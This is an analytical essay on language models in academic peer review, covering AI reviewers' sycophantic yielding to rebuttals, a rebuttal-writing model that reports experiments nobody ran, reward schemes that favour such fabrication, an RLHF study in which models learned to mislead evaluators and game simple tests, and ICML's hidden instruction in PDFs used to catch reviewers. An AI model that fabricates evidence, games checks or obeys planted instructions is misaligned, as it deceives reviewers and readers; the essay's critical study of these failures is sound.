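Nguyen and Bagci counted numbers that appeared in a review's summary as well as those in its criticisms and questions, so some reviewers may have repeated a wrong number without noticing the error. But in a pilot, a model that compared the correct and incorrect versions of a paper side by side usually preferred the correct one, so models can take such errors into account when they have something to compare the paper with.

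The scores responded weakly to almost everything. When Nguyen and Bagci removed the whole experiments section and every table, Opus lowered its score by about 6 points, Sonnet by about 2.5 and Haiku not at all. Their main test was whether wrong numbers lower a score as much as missing ones, and they had decided beforehand that it would count only if this removal lowered scores by at least 10 points. It didn't, so they call the test inconclusive. Still, if a score hardly falls when all the evidence is removed, it is a poor guide to whether a rebuttal has supplied evidence.

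### The case for AI reviewers

AI reviewers look much better when the task is to write useful criticism. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on drafts before authors submit them to journals. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their human review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews, and GPT-5.5 judged which review of each paper was better.

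GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in all 132 pairs where its choice didn't depend on their order, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). The AI reviews also won 87% to 100% of comparisons on particular aspects, such as methods or framing, as King and Worthington show. Three former journal editors, who didn't know which reviews came from AI, also chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, which suggests that GPT-5.5 wasn't simply favouring text by another model. According to Turner's *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026), the AI reviews kept their advantage over human reviews of similar length and over human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

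The best evidence comes from checking the reviews' claims against the papers. EconoTimes reports that 57 of 1,039 assessments of claims in the AI reviews found an error (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for the human reviews (15.9%). This check matters because the editors hadn't read the papers, so they couldn't tell whether a sharp criticism was true. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it had the full paper.

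In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) collects several criticisms of the study. A language model generated the aspects on which the reviews were compared, the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields, and the sample included little qualitative research. These are reasonable doubts about how far the result generalizes, but they don't explain the difference in false claims.

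Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 papers at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another at a cardiology journal in which AI reviews did better on five of seven criteria. In a Carnegie Mellon University test, expert scientists judged each criticism separately, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. Good AI reviews now seem at least competitive with good human ones as advice to authors.

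King and Worthington compared written reviews, with no rebuttals, and didn't study decisions about which papers to publish. The rapidPeer instructions tell reviewers not to concentrate on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal. So the study measures a different skill from the one Wang and colleagues tested.

### Steady scores and shared mistakes

An AI reviewer could also be useful for being more consistent than people. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, describes a University of Auckland study from October 2026 with nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The steadiest model, GPT-6-Sol, gave exactly the same scores in ten separate reviews for 56.5% of papers. (Despite Voss's title, those are the papers whose scores did not drift.)

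Ten identical results is a demanding standard, because a model that gives its usual score with probability $p$ each time will do so ten times in a row with probability $p^{10}$. Setting $p=0.945$ is enough to produce 57%, so the model may well repeat its usual score more than nine times in ten.

Consistent scores can still be wrong or easy to manipulate. In Li and colleagues' study, two of the three rewording methods made the AI reviewer's scores both higher and more consistent, which could make an undeserved score look more trustworthy.

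In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether several AI reviewers would correct one another's mistakes, using 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans' did. But a panel of eight different models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised.

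The reason is that the models make similar mistakes. In a simple model, if reviewers are equally accurate and any two have errors with a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ reviewers are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eight reviewers are worth 2.6, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. (The real comparison is more complicated, because human reviewers' errors are correlated too, though Wei and colleagues report that the AI reviewers' errors were two to four times as correlated.)

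The AI reviewers moved together during rebuttal and discussion, and their shared errors persisted through to the final decision. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) adds that when nine models acted as decision-makers, all nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews, but on only 5.8% after reading human ones. The conference may have been wrong in some of these cases. Still, if a misleading rebuttal works on one AI reviewer, adding more AI reviewers may offer little protection.

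### Better criticism, weaker resistance

An AI reviewer can write excellent criticism and still give way too easily to a rebuttal, because judging a rebuttal is a different task from finding a problem in a paper. The reviewer has to decide whether the authors have dealt with the problem while they insist that there wasn't one. For instance, a reviewer that spots a skipped case in a proof still has to check the lemma that the authors say covers it.

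Wang and colleagues attribute the yielding to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to avoid confrontation and to reconsider when someone contradicts them confidently. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the conversation may also contribute. Each revised version in their study got a new review, and criticism of the paper's weaknesses became harsher in 31.6% of rounds. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model was replying to an author who had just contradicted it, and no score fell. The measures differ, so this is only a hint, but it would be worth testing whether a separate model that hadn't written the review would better resist empty rebuttals.

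AI reviewers' scores also don't always match what they write. Nguyen and Bagci's reviewers quoted the wrong numbers but hardly changed their scores. In 15.8% of the rounds in which Yang and colleagues' system raised a paper's score, the reviews had become harsher about its weaknesses. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the science first, from the methods and results, and judging the writing separately. For a rebuttal, the equivalent would be to decide whether each objection has been answered, and with what evidence, before changing the score.

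## Do more persuasive replies lead to worse judgements?

More persuasive replies could lead to worse judgements, but no published study appears to have measured whether AI-written rebuttals make human reviewers' decisions less accurate. A persuasive reply improves the decision when the reviewer was wrong and harms it when the reviewer was right, so the overall effect depends on how often each happens and on whether persuasiveness helps true replies more than false ones. In experiments on other tasks, a single persuader who became more convincing made judges less accurate, while two opposed persuaders made them more accurate.

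### Correcting a mistaken review

Peer review produces many errors that a good reply could help to correct. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR 2027 from its first-round ratings, accepting the top 32% of papers by average score. Two in five of the papers in the top 32% by quality were rejected, as were a quarter of those in the top tenth. A rebuttal can clear up a misreading, though it can't remove ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

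Some authors have a valid answer but can't express it well. A researcher writing in a second language may lose a point because the reviewer can't follow the paragraph, and a newcomer may not know which objections to concede. In a 2017 survey that Liu and colleagues cite, about 30% of less experienced authors and 20% of experienced ones felt that they could have won over their reviewers if the conference had allowed rebuttals. This is stronger evidence that authors want rebuttals than that they would benefit from them, since some of those authors were presumably mistaken. He and colleagues intend RebuttalAgent as guidance for "fresh scholars" but report no test of whether it helps them.

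A reviewer may take clumsy English as a sign of careless work. Using a language model to improve the wording removes that cue, which can make the judgement of careful work fairer without adding any evidence. Unfortunately, it also removes the cue when the work really is careless.

A simple model shows how the gains and losses add up. Suppose a share $m$ of objections are mistaken, so that a reply rejecting them is true. The reviewer accepts a true reply with probability $t$ and a false one with probability $f$. The share of objections that the reviewer ends up judging correctly is

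$$A = m\,t + (1-m)(1-f)$$

Suppose better wording raises both $t$ and $f$ by 20 percentage points. If a quarter of objections are mistaken, accuracy falls by 10 points ($0.25\times20-0.75\times20=-10$). If three quarters are mistaken, it rises by 10 points.

Extra persuasiveness that helps true and false replies equally therefore improves accuracy only when most objections are wrong, which seems unlikely. In the Harvard comparison of AI and human reviews, about 16% of the checks on the human reviewers' claims found an error. Those reviewers were well paid, and conference reviewers may do worse. But even if a quarter of conference reviewers' objections are mistaken, extra persuasiveness has to help true replies more than three times as much as false ones to improve accuracy.

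### Experiments that the model can't have run

One of the replies that He and colleagues showcase would probably make a judgement worse. The paper under review models objects that change shape, and relates each observed shape to a fixed reference version in a "canonical space". The reviewer couldn't find a definition of this space, and asked how the authors chose it and whether the choice affects performance.

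According to RebuttalAgent's reply, the authors ran additional experiments that varied how they sampled points and the range they started from. Performance was supposedly robust to reasonable choices, though importance sampling converged slightly faster and covered the space better, particularly when objects deformed a lot. The reply also says the revised manuscript defines the space and discusses these points thoroughly.

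RebuttalAgent is given only the review, the comment and an extract from the submitted paper, none of which could contain the results of experiments that the authors ran after reading the review. If the submitted paper had already compared sampling methods, the experiments wouldn't be "additional". The model might have learned the results from a real rebuttal during training, but an author using it couldn't know that.

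He and colleagues nevertheless discuss the experiments as though someone had run them. In their commentary, they describe "additional ablation studies" (tests that change or remove one part of a method) and say the full details are in the appendix of the revised manuscript. They praise the reply for its rigour and openness.

They also print a reply to the same comment from Qwen3-8B, the model that RebuttalAgent is built on. In that reply, the choice of canonical space significantly affects performance, while in RebuttalAgent's, performance is robust to the choice. The replies also describe the method in opposite directions. Qwen3-8B's describes sampling points in the observed space and mapping them back to the canonical space, while RebuttalAgent's describes sampling in the canonical space and mapping the points to the observed one. Both cite the same equation, so at least one probably has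 the method backwards. A reviewer who favoured the more thorough reply might therefore be choosing the incorrect one.

Modelling the reviewer may have contributed to the problem. He and colleagues say the reply was strong because it met a "deeper expectation" behind the comment, the wish for experimental evidence. That reading of the reviewer is plausible, but a system that infers that a reviewer wants evidence, and has none, must either say so or make some up. If it makes some up, an accurate profile will help it invent the evidence that the reviewer most wants to see.

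### Why the training favours such claims

In their ethics statement, He and colleagues say that leaving requests for new experiments out of the training data prevents the model from fabricating evidence, but the showcase suggests otherwise. A question about whether a choice affects performance isn't worded as a request for an experiment, so a filter looking for comments like "compare your method with baseline X" could easily miss it. Leaving out the requests also means the model gets less practice at giving an honest answer, such as "we have not tested this".

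The rewards then favour inventing an experiment over admitting that none was done. A sentence reporting an extra experiment can earn marks for persuasiveness, because it offers evidence, and for constructiveness, because it describes an action taken. An honest admission that nobody has compared the sampling methods offers no evidence and describes no action. The judge, like the model, sees only an extract from the paper, so it can detect an invented experiment only if the claim contradicts something in the text it was given.

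Suppose an invented result earns one extra point when the judge believes it and loses five when the judge catches it. Inventing results then raises the expected score as long as the judge catches fewer than one in six. A larger penalty won't help much if the judge has almost no way to catch them.

One part of the reward uses a judge that compares the model's analysis and strategy with a reference version and has instructions to penalise hallucinations, meaning made-up content. The scoring instructions for the reply itself include no such penalty. The diversity term doesn't penalise made-up content either, because it scores style and structure, not correctness. Its example of good style begins "We have now corrected this number throughout the manuscript", which is another report of a completed revision. The term discourages numbered lists, but it can still reward claims about things that never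 happened if they are written in flowing prose.

Ma and colleagues use placeholders and ban invented numbers, but their instructions can still lead to unsupported conclusions. The sample sentence leaves the accuracy blank while already stating that the method is "outperforming the baseline", so an author who fills in the number must remember to check the conclusion too. The same instructions refer to "speculative" experimental data marked with an asterisk, and ask for a text that, asterisk aside, doesn't immediately look machine-written. These lines may be left over from an earlier version, but they don't fit well with the ban.

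### Promises

A rebuttal can also win a point by promising work that the authors haven't done. In the showcase about evidence variables, RebuttalAgent's final version commits the authors to a new subsection and a worked example. The system cannot check whether they have the time or space for either.

Human authors make many such promises without help. In *Commitment Checklist*, Chen and Gurevych (2026) used language models to extract authors' commitments from ICLR rebuttals and look for each one in the final paper. Kong and colleagues cite this audit in their survey.

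| | ICLR 2025 | EMNLP 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 7,192 | 1,050 |
| Commitments per paper, average | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| Most commitments for one paper | 59 | 21 |
| Share unfulfilled in the final version | 24% | 27% |
| Share of the unfulfilled that concern experiments or comparisons | 28% | 32% |

At ICLR, papers have nearly three unfulfilled commitments each on average, of which slightly less than one is a missing experiment or comparison. Missing discussions, including those of limitations, make up another 16% of the unfulfilled commitments, and unreleased code or data make up 5%.

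The 24% figure is quite uncertain. In a check on 600 commitments, the language models agreed with human annotators only 74% to 78% of the time. A checker that wrongly flagged a quarter of kept promises would report about 25% as broken even if authors had kept every promise. That is an extreme case, because the checker may also have missed broken promises. The annotators may also have been wrong, since the task is hard even for people and Chen and Gurevych describe them only as native English speakers.

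By Arbuzov and colleagues' figures, ICLR accepted fewer than 4,000 papers in 2025, so the audit's 7,192 papers must include many that it rejected. Rejected papers had no final version, and Chen and Gurevych don't explain how they handled them.

The audit counts statements such as "We have added" as commitments, along with promises such as "We will add". Its results don't separate the promises from the claims of finished work, which include the kind that RebuttalAgent invents. They also don't show which rebuttals a language model helped to write.

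Chen and Gurevych warn against reading unfulfilled commitments as bad faith. Authors may run out of time or computing power, or run the experiment and get a disappointing result. Reviewers also ask for many experiments that hardly matter to the paper's claims, which puts pressure on authors to promise them. Even when authors promise in good faith, the reviewer's judgement can suffer. A reviewer who raises a score because of a promised experiment has in effect assumed that the result will be favourable. If it isn't, and the authors leave it out, readers of the final paper won't learn that the score depended on it.

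It is unclear how much promises influence scores. In Kargaran and colleagues' analysis, promises of future work were associated with only a very slight increase in the chance of a higher score. Promises also vary in how firmly they commit the authors. *RbtAct*, a 2026 system that learns from rebuttals to write more useful reviews, has a separate label for vague commitments, defined as those that give no location in the paper, product or date. A specific promise is easier to check later, but it is probably also more convincing. Rewarding a model for constructiveness therefore encourages it to make specific promises on the authors' behalf.

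### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the reward depends on approval rather than correctness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

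The experiment used two small models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
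|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on general preferences | 9.4 | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Questions, reward based on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The models' own correctness barely changed. With the second reward, evaluators were wrong 59% of the time about a question with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. They weren't putting in less effort, because they used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

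Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. On a question about open-access publishing, it supported a wrong answer with what looked like quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator accepted the answer and gave the statistics as a reason. The programming model learned to write code that passed the few simple tests evaluators usually tried. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

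When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The difference therefore came from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

RebuttalAgent's training has the same weakness, since its reward depends on how well supported a reply looks. The comparison isn't exact, because that reward comes from a language model, and a trick that works on a model may not work on people. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also weren't experts reviewing work in their own field, and both of their models are small and old by now. But He and colleagues' human raters rated RebuttalAgent highly for persuasiveness, and they couldn't check whether the experiments in its replies had happened either.

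### One persuader or two

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reports a more hopeful result. The questions came from the same reading test, this time about science fiction stories, and the judges couldn't see the stories. In a debate, two copies of a model that had read the story argued for opposite answers. In what the paper calls a consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. In both, a tool marked every quotation that really appeared in the story.

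| What the judge had | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 60% | 48% |
| One persuader | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed persuaders | 88% | 76% |

Human judges did much better with one persuader than with none, even though the persuader argued for the wrong answer half the time. One-sided argument can therefore be useful, as long as it includes real evidence. The model judges benefited much less from the persuader, perhaps for the same reason that AI reviewers give in to empty rebuttals.

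Khan and colleagues then made the persuaders more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and having another model pick the most convincing one. This made the model judges more accurate when two persuaders argued opposite sides, but less accurate when there was only one persuader.

The earlier formula helps to explain the second result. With half the assigned answers correct, it becomes

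$$A=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{t-f}{2}$$

If a judge sees equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, and accepts 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, its accuracy is 70%. If better arguments raise these figures to 95% and 75%, accuracy falls to 60%. A perfect persuader would win every time, leaving the judge right half the time. A persuader that already does well when it is right can improve mostly by winning more often when it is wrong. Khan and colleagues found this pattern. They suggest that their models already argued well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, so searching for more convincing arguments gave the models a chance to discover deceptive ones.

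As persuaders in a debate become more skilled, the one with the wrong answer argues better, but so does the opponent who can expose the error. The persuader with the correct answer had an advantage, which grew with the persuaders' skill.

### A reviewer has no opponent to rely on

A rebuttal is closer to the consultancy than to the debate. The reviewer who raised the objection must both look for flaws in the authors' answer and decide who is right. Nobody else has the job of reading the authors' evidence and arguing against them. Other reviewers and the area chair may do so, but they have their own reading, and none of them has the authors' data.

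Letting the judge ask questions may not make up for a missing opponent. In the consultancies, the judges' most common mistake was failing to get the misleading persuader to reveal the key quotations. In the debates, human judges were no more accurate when they could ask questions than when they only read the transcript. A reviewer with one follow-up message has even less opportunity to ask questions.

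Reviewers have some advantages over Khan and colleagues' judges. They have the paper, so they can check whether it contains what the authors say it does, and they usually know the field. Authors also choose what to defend, so they are probably right more often than a persuader whose position is wrong half the time. Their reputations suffer if someone later catches them inventing results.

These advantages are weakest when the reply reports new work. Khan and colleagues say that their result depends on verified quotations, because without them a debater could make up a different story in which its answer was correct. When a reply describes an experiment that isn't in the paper, a reader can't verify the claim with a quotation from the paper.

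Checking results takes more time and resources than a reviewer can offer, even with access to code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an AI agent that audited 133 results from conference papers. The agent couldn't complete a full reproduction of 68 of them with the time or resources available. Of the 48 whose code ran successfully, three needed action from the authors because the output didn't match or was incomplete. A rebuttal often gives the reviewer only a sentence about an experiment, with no code to run.

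The reviewer's confidence may also matter. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models argued for true or false answers. False arguments persuaded people as well as true ones when they were unsure, but did relatively worse when people were already confident of the truth. True arguments had a smaller advantage over false ones when language models wrote them than when people did. This could be because the models are more persuasive in general, in which case the advantage may shrink further as they improve.

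Confidence did not reliably protect people, though, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If reviewers behave similarly, a false reply is most dangerous when a reviewer has rated their own confidence at 2 out of 5. That reviewer is also more likely to have misunderstood the paper, and so to need a good reply.

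## What are review venues doing about it?

Conferences and journals have so far concentrated on how reviewers use language models and on whether authors understand the papers they submit. They have done much less about what authors claim in rebuttals, and most of the new measures wouldn't stop authors from reporting an experiment that nobody ran. Broken promises to revise a paper are easier to deal with, because a venue can have reviewers read the revised version before deciding whether to accept it.

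### Who uses a language model on rebuttals?

Figures on the use of language models during rebuttals exist for reviewers and area chairs, but apparently not for authors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,486 people who had reviewed for ICML 2026 or overseen its reviews. Among reviewers whose rules permitted some use of language models, 15.3% had used one to understand, evaluate or respond to authors' rebuttals. Of the 72 area chairs who described their own use, 12.5% (nine people) had used one on rebuttals, and 45.8% had used one to combine the reviewers' opinions during the discussion. Authors may therefore be writing partly for a model even when they think their reader is a person.

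These figures are rough because fewer than one in ten eligible people answered and award-winning reviewers were overrepresented.

The rules also don't fully cover rebuttals. ICML's *LLM Policy* applies to reviewers' discussions of papers as well as their reviews, so a reviewer under a complete ban can't use a model on a rebuttal. The more permissive of ICML's two policies doesn't mention rebuttals, but it forbids reviewers to delegate their judgement of the paper, and deciding whether a reply has answered an objection seems to be part of that judgement.

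### The ICML 2026 experiment

Under ICML's conservative policy, reviewers could not use language models at all. Under the permissive policy, they could use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29% of papers.

Kim and colleagues randomly switched a tenth of the remaining papers (1,686) to the ban and compared them with the 15,191 that stayed under the permissive policy.

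| Outcome | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length is statistically significant. Area chairs also rated the reviews 0.08 higher under the permissive policy, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and about half of that gap disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length.

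The experiment measured the effect of a policy, though, and many reviewers broke theirs. In the survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Reviewers often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known what was allowed.

Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned policies to reviewers who were happy with either, and compared the two groups' scores on the same 940 papers. The average difference was 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071, which suggests that the choice of policy made little difference to average scores. The effect of the models themselves is harder to estimate, because the estimate depends on how much the policy changed their use. If the policy changes the share of reviewers using a model by $p$, and using one changes a score by $x$ points,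 the policy changes the average score by $px$. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using a model, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. With $p=0.69$, the largest effect of using a model that fits the interval is about 0.1 points. But Pangram, an AI-text detector, found a gap of only 13 percentage points between the two groups' reviews, and $p=0.13$ would allow an effect of more than half a point.

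The study also doesn't show whether AI-written rebuttals persuade reviewers. The two policies applied to reviewers, not authors, and Kim and colleagues didn't report how scores changed after the rebuttal.

### Catching reviewers, and declining papers

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML enforced its ban. Each submitted PDF contained a hidden instruction for any language model that read it to include two phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into the form, the phrases would usually appear in the review. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

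The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML rejected 497 papers because the person reviewing on their authors' behalf was one of those reviewers. The 506 were fewer than 5% of the reviewers under the ban, but 22.5% of survey respondents admitted using a model, even though the survey excluded anyone who had been caught. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap is easy to get around and may catch only the most careless users.

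AI-text detectors cover more cases but make more mistakes. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) set one detector strictly enough to flag only one in a thousand reviews from before 2023, and it flagged 35.5% of the reviews at ICML 2025, which had banned language models completely. But when a second detector was set equally strictly, the two gave conflicting results on whether the share of flagged reviews at ICLR had kept rising from 2025 to 2027. Estimates of how many AI-written reviews detectors miss also vary widely. In *Gen-Review* (2025), a detector recognised all of the AI-written reviews the researchers had generated, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) cites an evaluation in which detectors classified up to 40% of such reviews as human-written.

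Detectors can also lead to false accusations. Kim and colleagues cite a test on about 50,000 reviews in which detectors often labelled reviews as AI-written when a person had written them and a model had polished them. ICML 2026 had 90,822 reviews in its main track, so even a 1% false alarm rate could lead to about 900 false accusations.

Detectors would be even less useful for rebuttals. Many authors have a legitimate reason to use a model to correct their English, and a detector doesn't check whether a polished sentence is true. It would also miss a made-up result that an author typed by hand.

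Some reviewers act on such evidence anyway. Hullman and Siddiq (2026) maintain the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, a pledge to decline invitations to review papers whose prose seems mostly AI-generated. They argue that a reviewer of such a paper has less reason to assume its claims reflect the authors' own judgement, and that reviewers may choose where to spend their unpaid time. They concede that prose is an imperfect signal, and say they want to push venues to check authors' involvement before sending papers out for review.

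That is a reasonable use of a reviewer's freedom, but an author who relied on a model only for the English may lose a good reviewer, and the paper may go to someone less careful. The pledge also takes effect before the review begins, so it does not affect an AI-written rebuttal for a human-written paper.

### Adding an AI review

Another approach is to use language models openly. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added one AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. King and Worthington note that the AI reviews were clearly labelled. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that a system built on GPT-5 wrote all of them in less than a day.

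AAAI then surveyed the people involved. About one in seven of the committee members and chairs who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and more than half said it hadn't. About half agreed that the AI reviews had found problems human reviewers would have missed, though respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor problems. These are opinions, so they don't show whether the changed evaluations were better.

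Other venues have followed. In July 2026, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) began giving every submission an AI review that covers only the soundness of the work. The AISTATS 2027 *Call for Papers* scheduled an AI review to be released alongside the human ones on November 16, the day the rebuttal period began. AISTATS authors have presumably been answering the AI review's objections in front of human reviewers. AI reviewers tend to give in when authors contradict them, but this matters less if people decide whether the authors' answers are good enough.

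### What the rules say about false claims

The rules on rebuttals are quite precise about length and format but more general about truth. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, ICLR 2026 required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and take responsibility for the output. False claims and fabricated content broke the conference's code of ethics whether or not a model had produced them. That wording seems broad enough to cover a rebuttal.

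*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) summarises the policies of many venues. It lists ICLR and ICML among those that hold human authors responsible for all content, and NeurIPS and ACL among those that require authors to report substantial AI use and verify generated claims. It also lists limits on what reviewers may do with language models in ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system that ACL's conferences share.

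Venues are increasingly requiring authors to disclose AI-generated text instead of banning it. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, used to ban such text in papers. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2027 conference permits it if authors disclose it and take full responsibility.

Disclosing AI use takes little effort, but it seems unlikely to stop fabrication. A reviewer who knows that a language model helped with the rebuttal still doesn't know which sentences to doubt. Disclosure may also hurt honest authors, while people with something to hide can leave it out. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which more than half of employees reported hiding their use of AI at work. It might help more if authors stated, for each new result, who ran the experiment, when, and where they stored the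 output. They could still lie, but their claims would be specific enough for someone to check later.

### Tying each claim to the paper

Venues could also require authors to cite a location in the manuscript for every factual claim in a rebuttal, much as Ma and colleagues' tool already does. This would have caught RebuttalAgent's reply about canonical space, because its "additional experiments" were not in the submitted paper.

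The evidence for this is indirect but encouraging. Khan and colleagues thought that the success of their debates depended on verified quotations. Khatri and Patwardhan found that giving a model relevant literature made its rebuttals more factually correct, though no better at refuting the reviewer. (A model judge did the scoring.)

The main drawback is that every reference uses up characters, and someone also has to look up the passages. A reference also can't show that the argument built on it is sound. RebuttalAgent could have cited the exact equation where LatCo uses softplus and still misdescribed what softplus does.

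Even when a rebuttal correctly cites where a result appears in the paper, the result may not be real. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that describe their results as placeholders or contain blanks. One says of its tables that "all values are simulated placeholder results". Shah cautions that these statements don't show whether anyone used AI or meant to mislead. The 20 papers are a tiny share of the roughly 60,000 that ICLR received, but Shah's search could find only papers whose authors had left the placeholder text or blanks in.

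### Checking promises before the decision

A venue could extract the commitments from each rebuttal and check them against the final paper. Chen and Gurevych's audit shows that a model can do this, but with about three doubtful verdicts per ICLR paper, the results aren't reliable enough to justify punishing anyone. The list of commitments could still be useful to an area chair, or to authors who have lost track of what they agreed to do.

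It would be simpler to decide on a paper after its authors have revised it. FAccT (2026) is introducing this for its 2027 conference. The first decision will be to accept a paper, reject it or ask for revisions, and revised papers will go through another review. Jacobs and colleagues say authors' rebuttals will now accompany these revisions. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* let authors update a paper while they discuss it with reviewers, as ICLR does.

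This directly addresses the problem of promises, because a reviewer can check whether the new subsection exists and whether the promised comparison came out well. It is weaker against fabrication, because a language model can also write a full table with settings and error bars, though the table gives a reviewer more to examine than a sentence about "slightly faster convergence". It also adds a second round of reading for reviewers who already complain of overwork, and makes authors wait longer. FAccT's version is new and has no results yet.

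### A reader who took no part in the exchange

A reviewer who judges a rebuttal is also the person it contradicts. A venue could instead show the objection, the reply and the paper to someone new, and ask only whether the reply answers the objection. This might work particularly well with AI reviewers, if they give in because an author has told them they are wrong.

A second reader would help much less with invented experiments, which they can't check any better than the reviewer can. Khan and colleagues' judges did best when two persuaders argued opposite sides, so a second reader assigned to attack the reply may be more useful than one who just gives another opinion.

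The extra work depends on how often venues use a second reader. If ICML asked for one whenever a reviewer raised a score, and its reviewers raised scores as often as those at ICLR 2025, it would need about 21,000 extra readings. An AI reader would add little work, but if the reviewer or the area chair has also used a language model on the rebuttal, the models may well miss the same problems.

Area chairs already act as second readers to some extent, and ICLR 2026 may have had to depend on them more than usual. After a leak of reviewers' identities, it reportedly reset scores to their pre-discussion values. This would have stopped rebuttals from affecting the outcome in the usual way, by raising a reviewer's score. Chairs could still read the replies and be persuaded by them, so the reset wouldn't show that rebuttals are unnecessary.

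### Asking authors to explain

Several venues now want authors to show that they understand their own work. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has the most ambitious rules. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, authors therefore submit under their own names, may appear on at most five papers, and agree to have them posted publicly. Naming the authors is meant to ensure that they stand behind the work. Public posting lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality, and discourages unfinished drafts.

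Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but require a visible human author to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video can't add claims, correct errors or supply a missing proof, so authors can't use it to introduce new evidence as they could in a rebuttal.

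STOC received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos total nearly 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if only one member watches each video. STOC describes the rules as experiments, and it won't announce its decisions until February 2027. One weakness of the videos is that an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote, and nobody can interrupt to ask a question.

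Interviewing authors can help with that problem. A TMLR editor-in-chief invited authors from ten submissions to discuss their papers, and most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about them. The journal was already about to reject these submissions without review, so the result is weak evidence about authors in general. From January 2027, some authors will have to take an automated interview before their submissions get a full review, according to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026).

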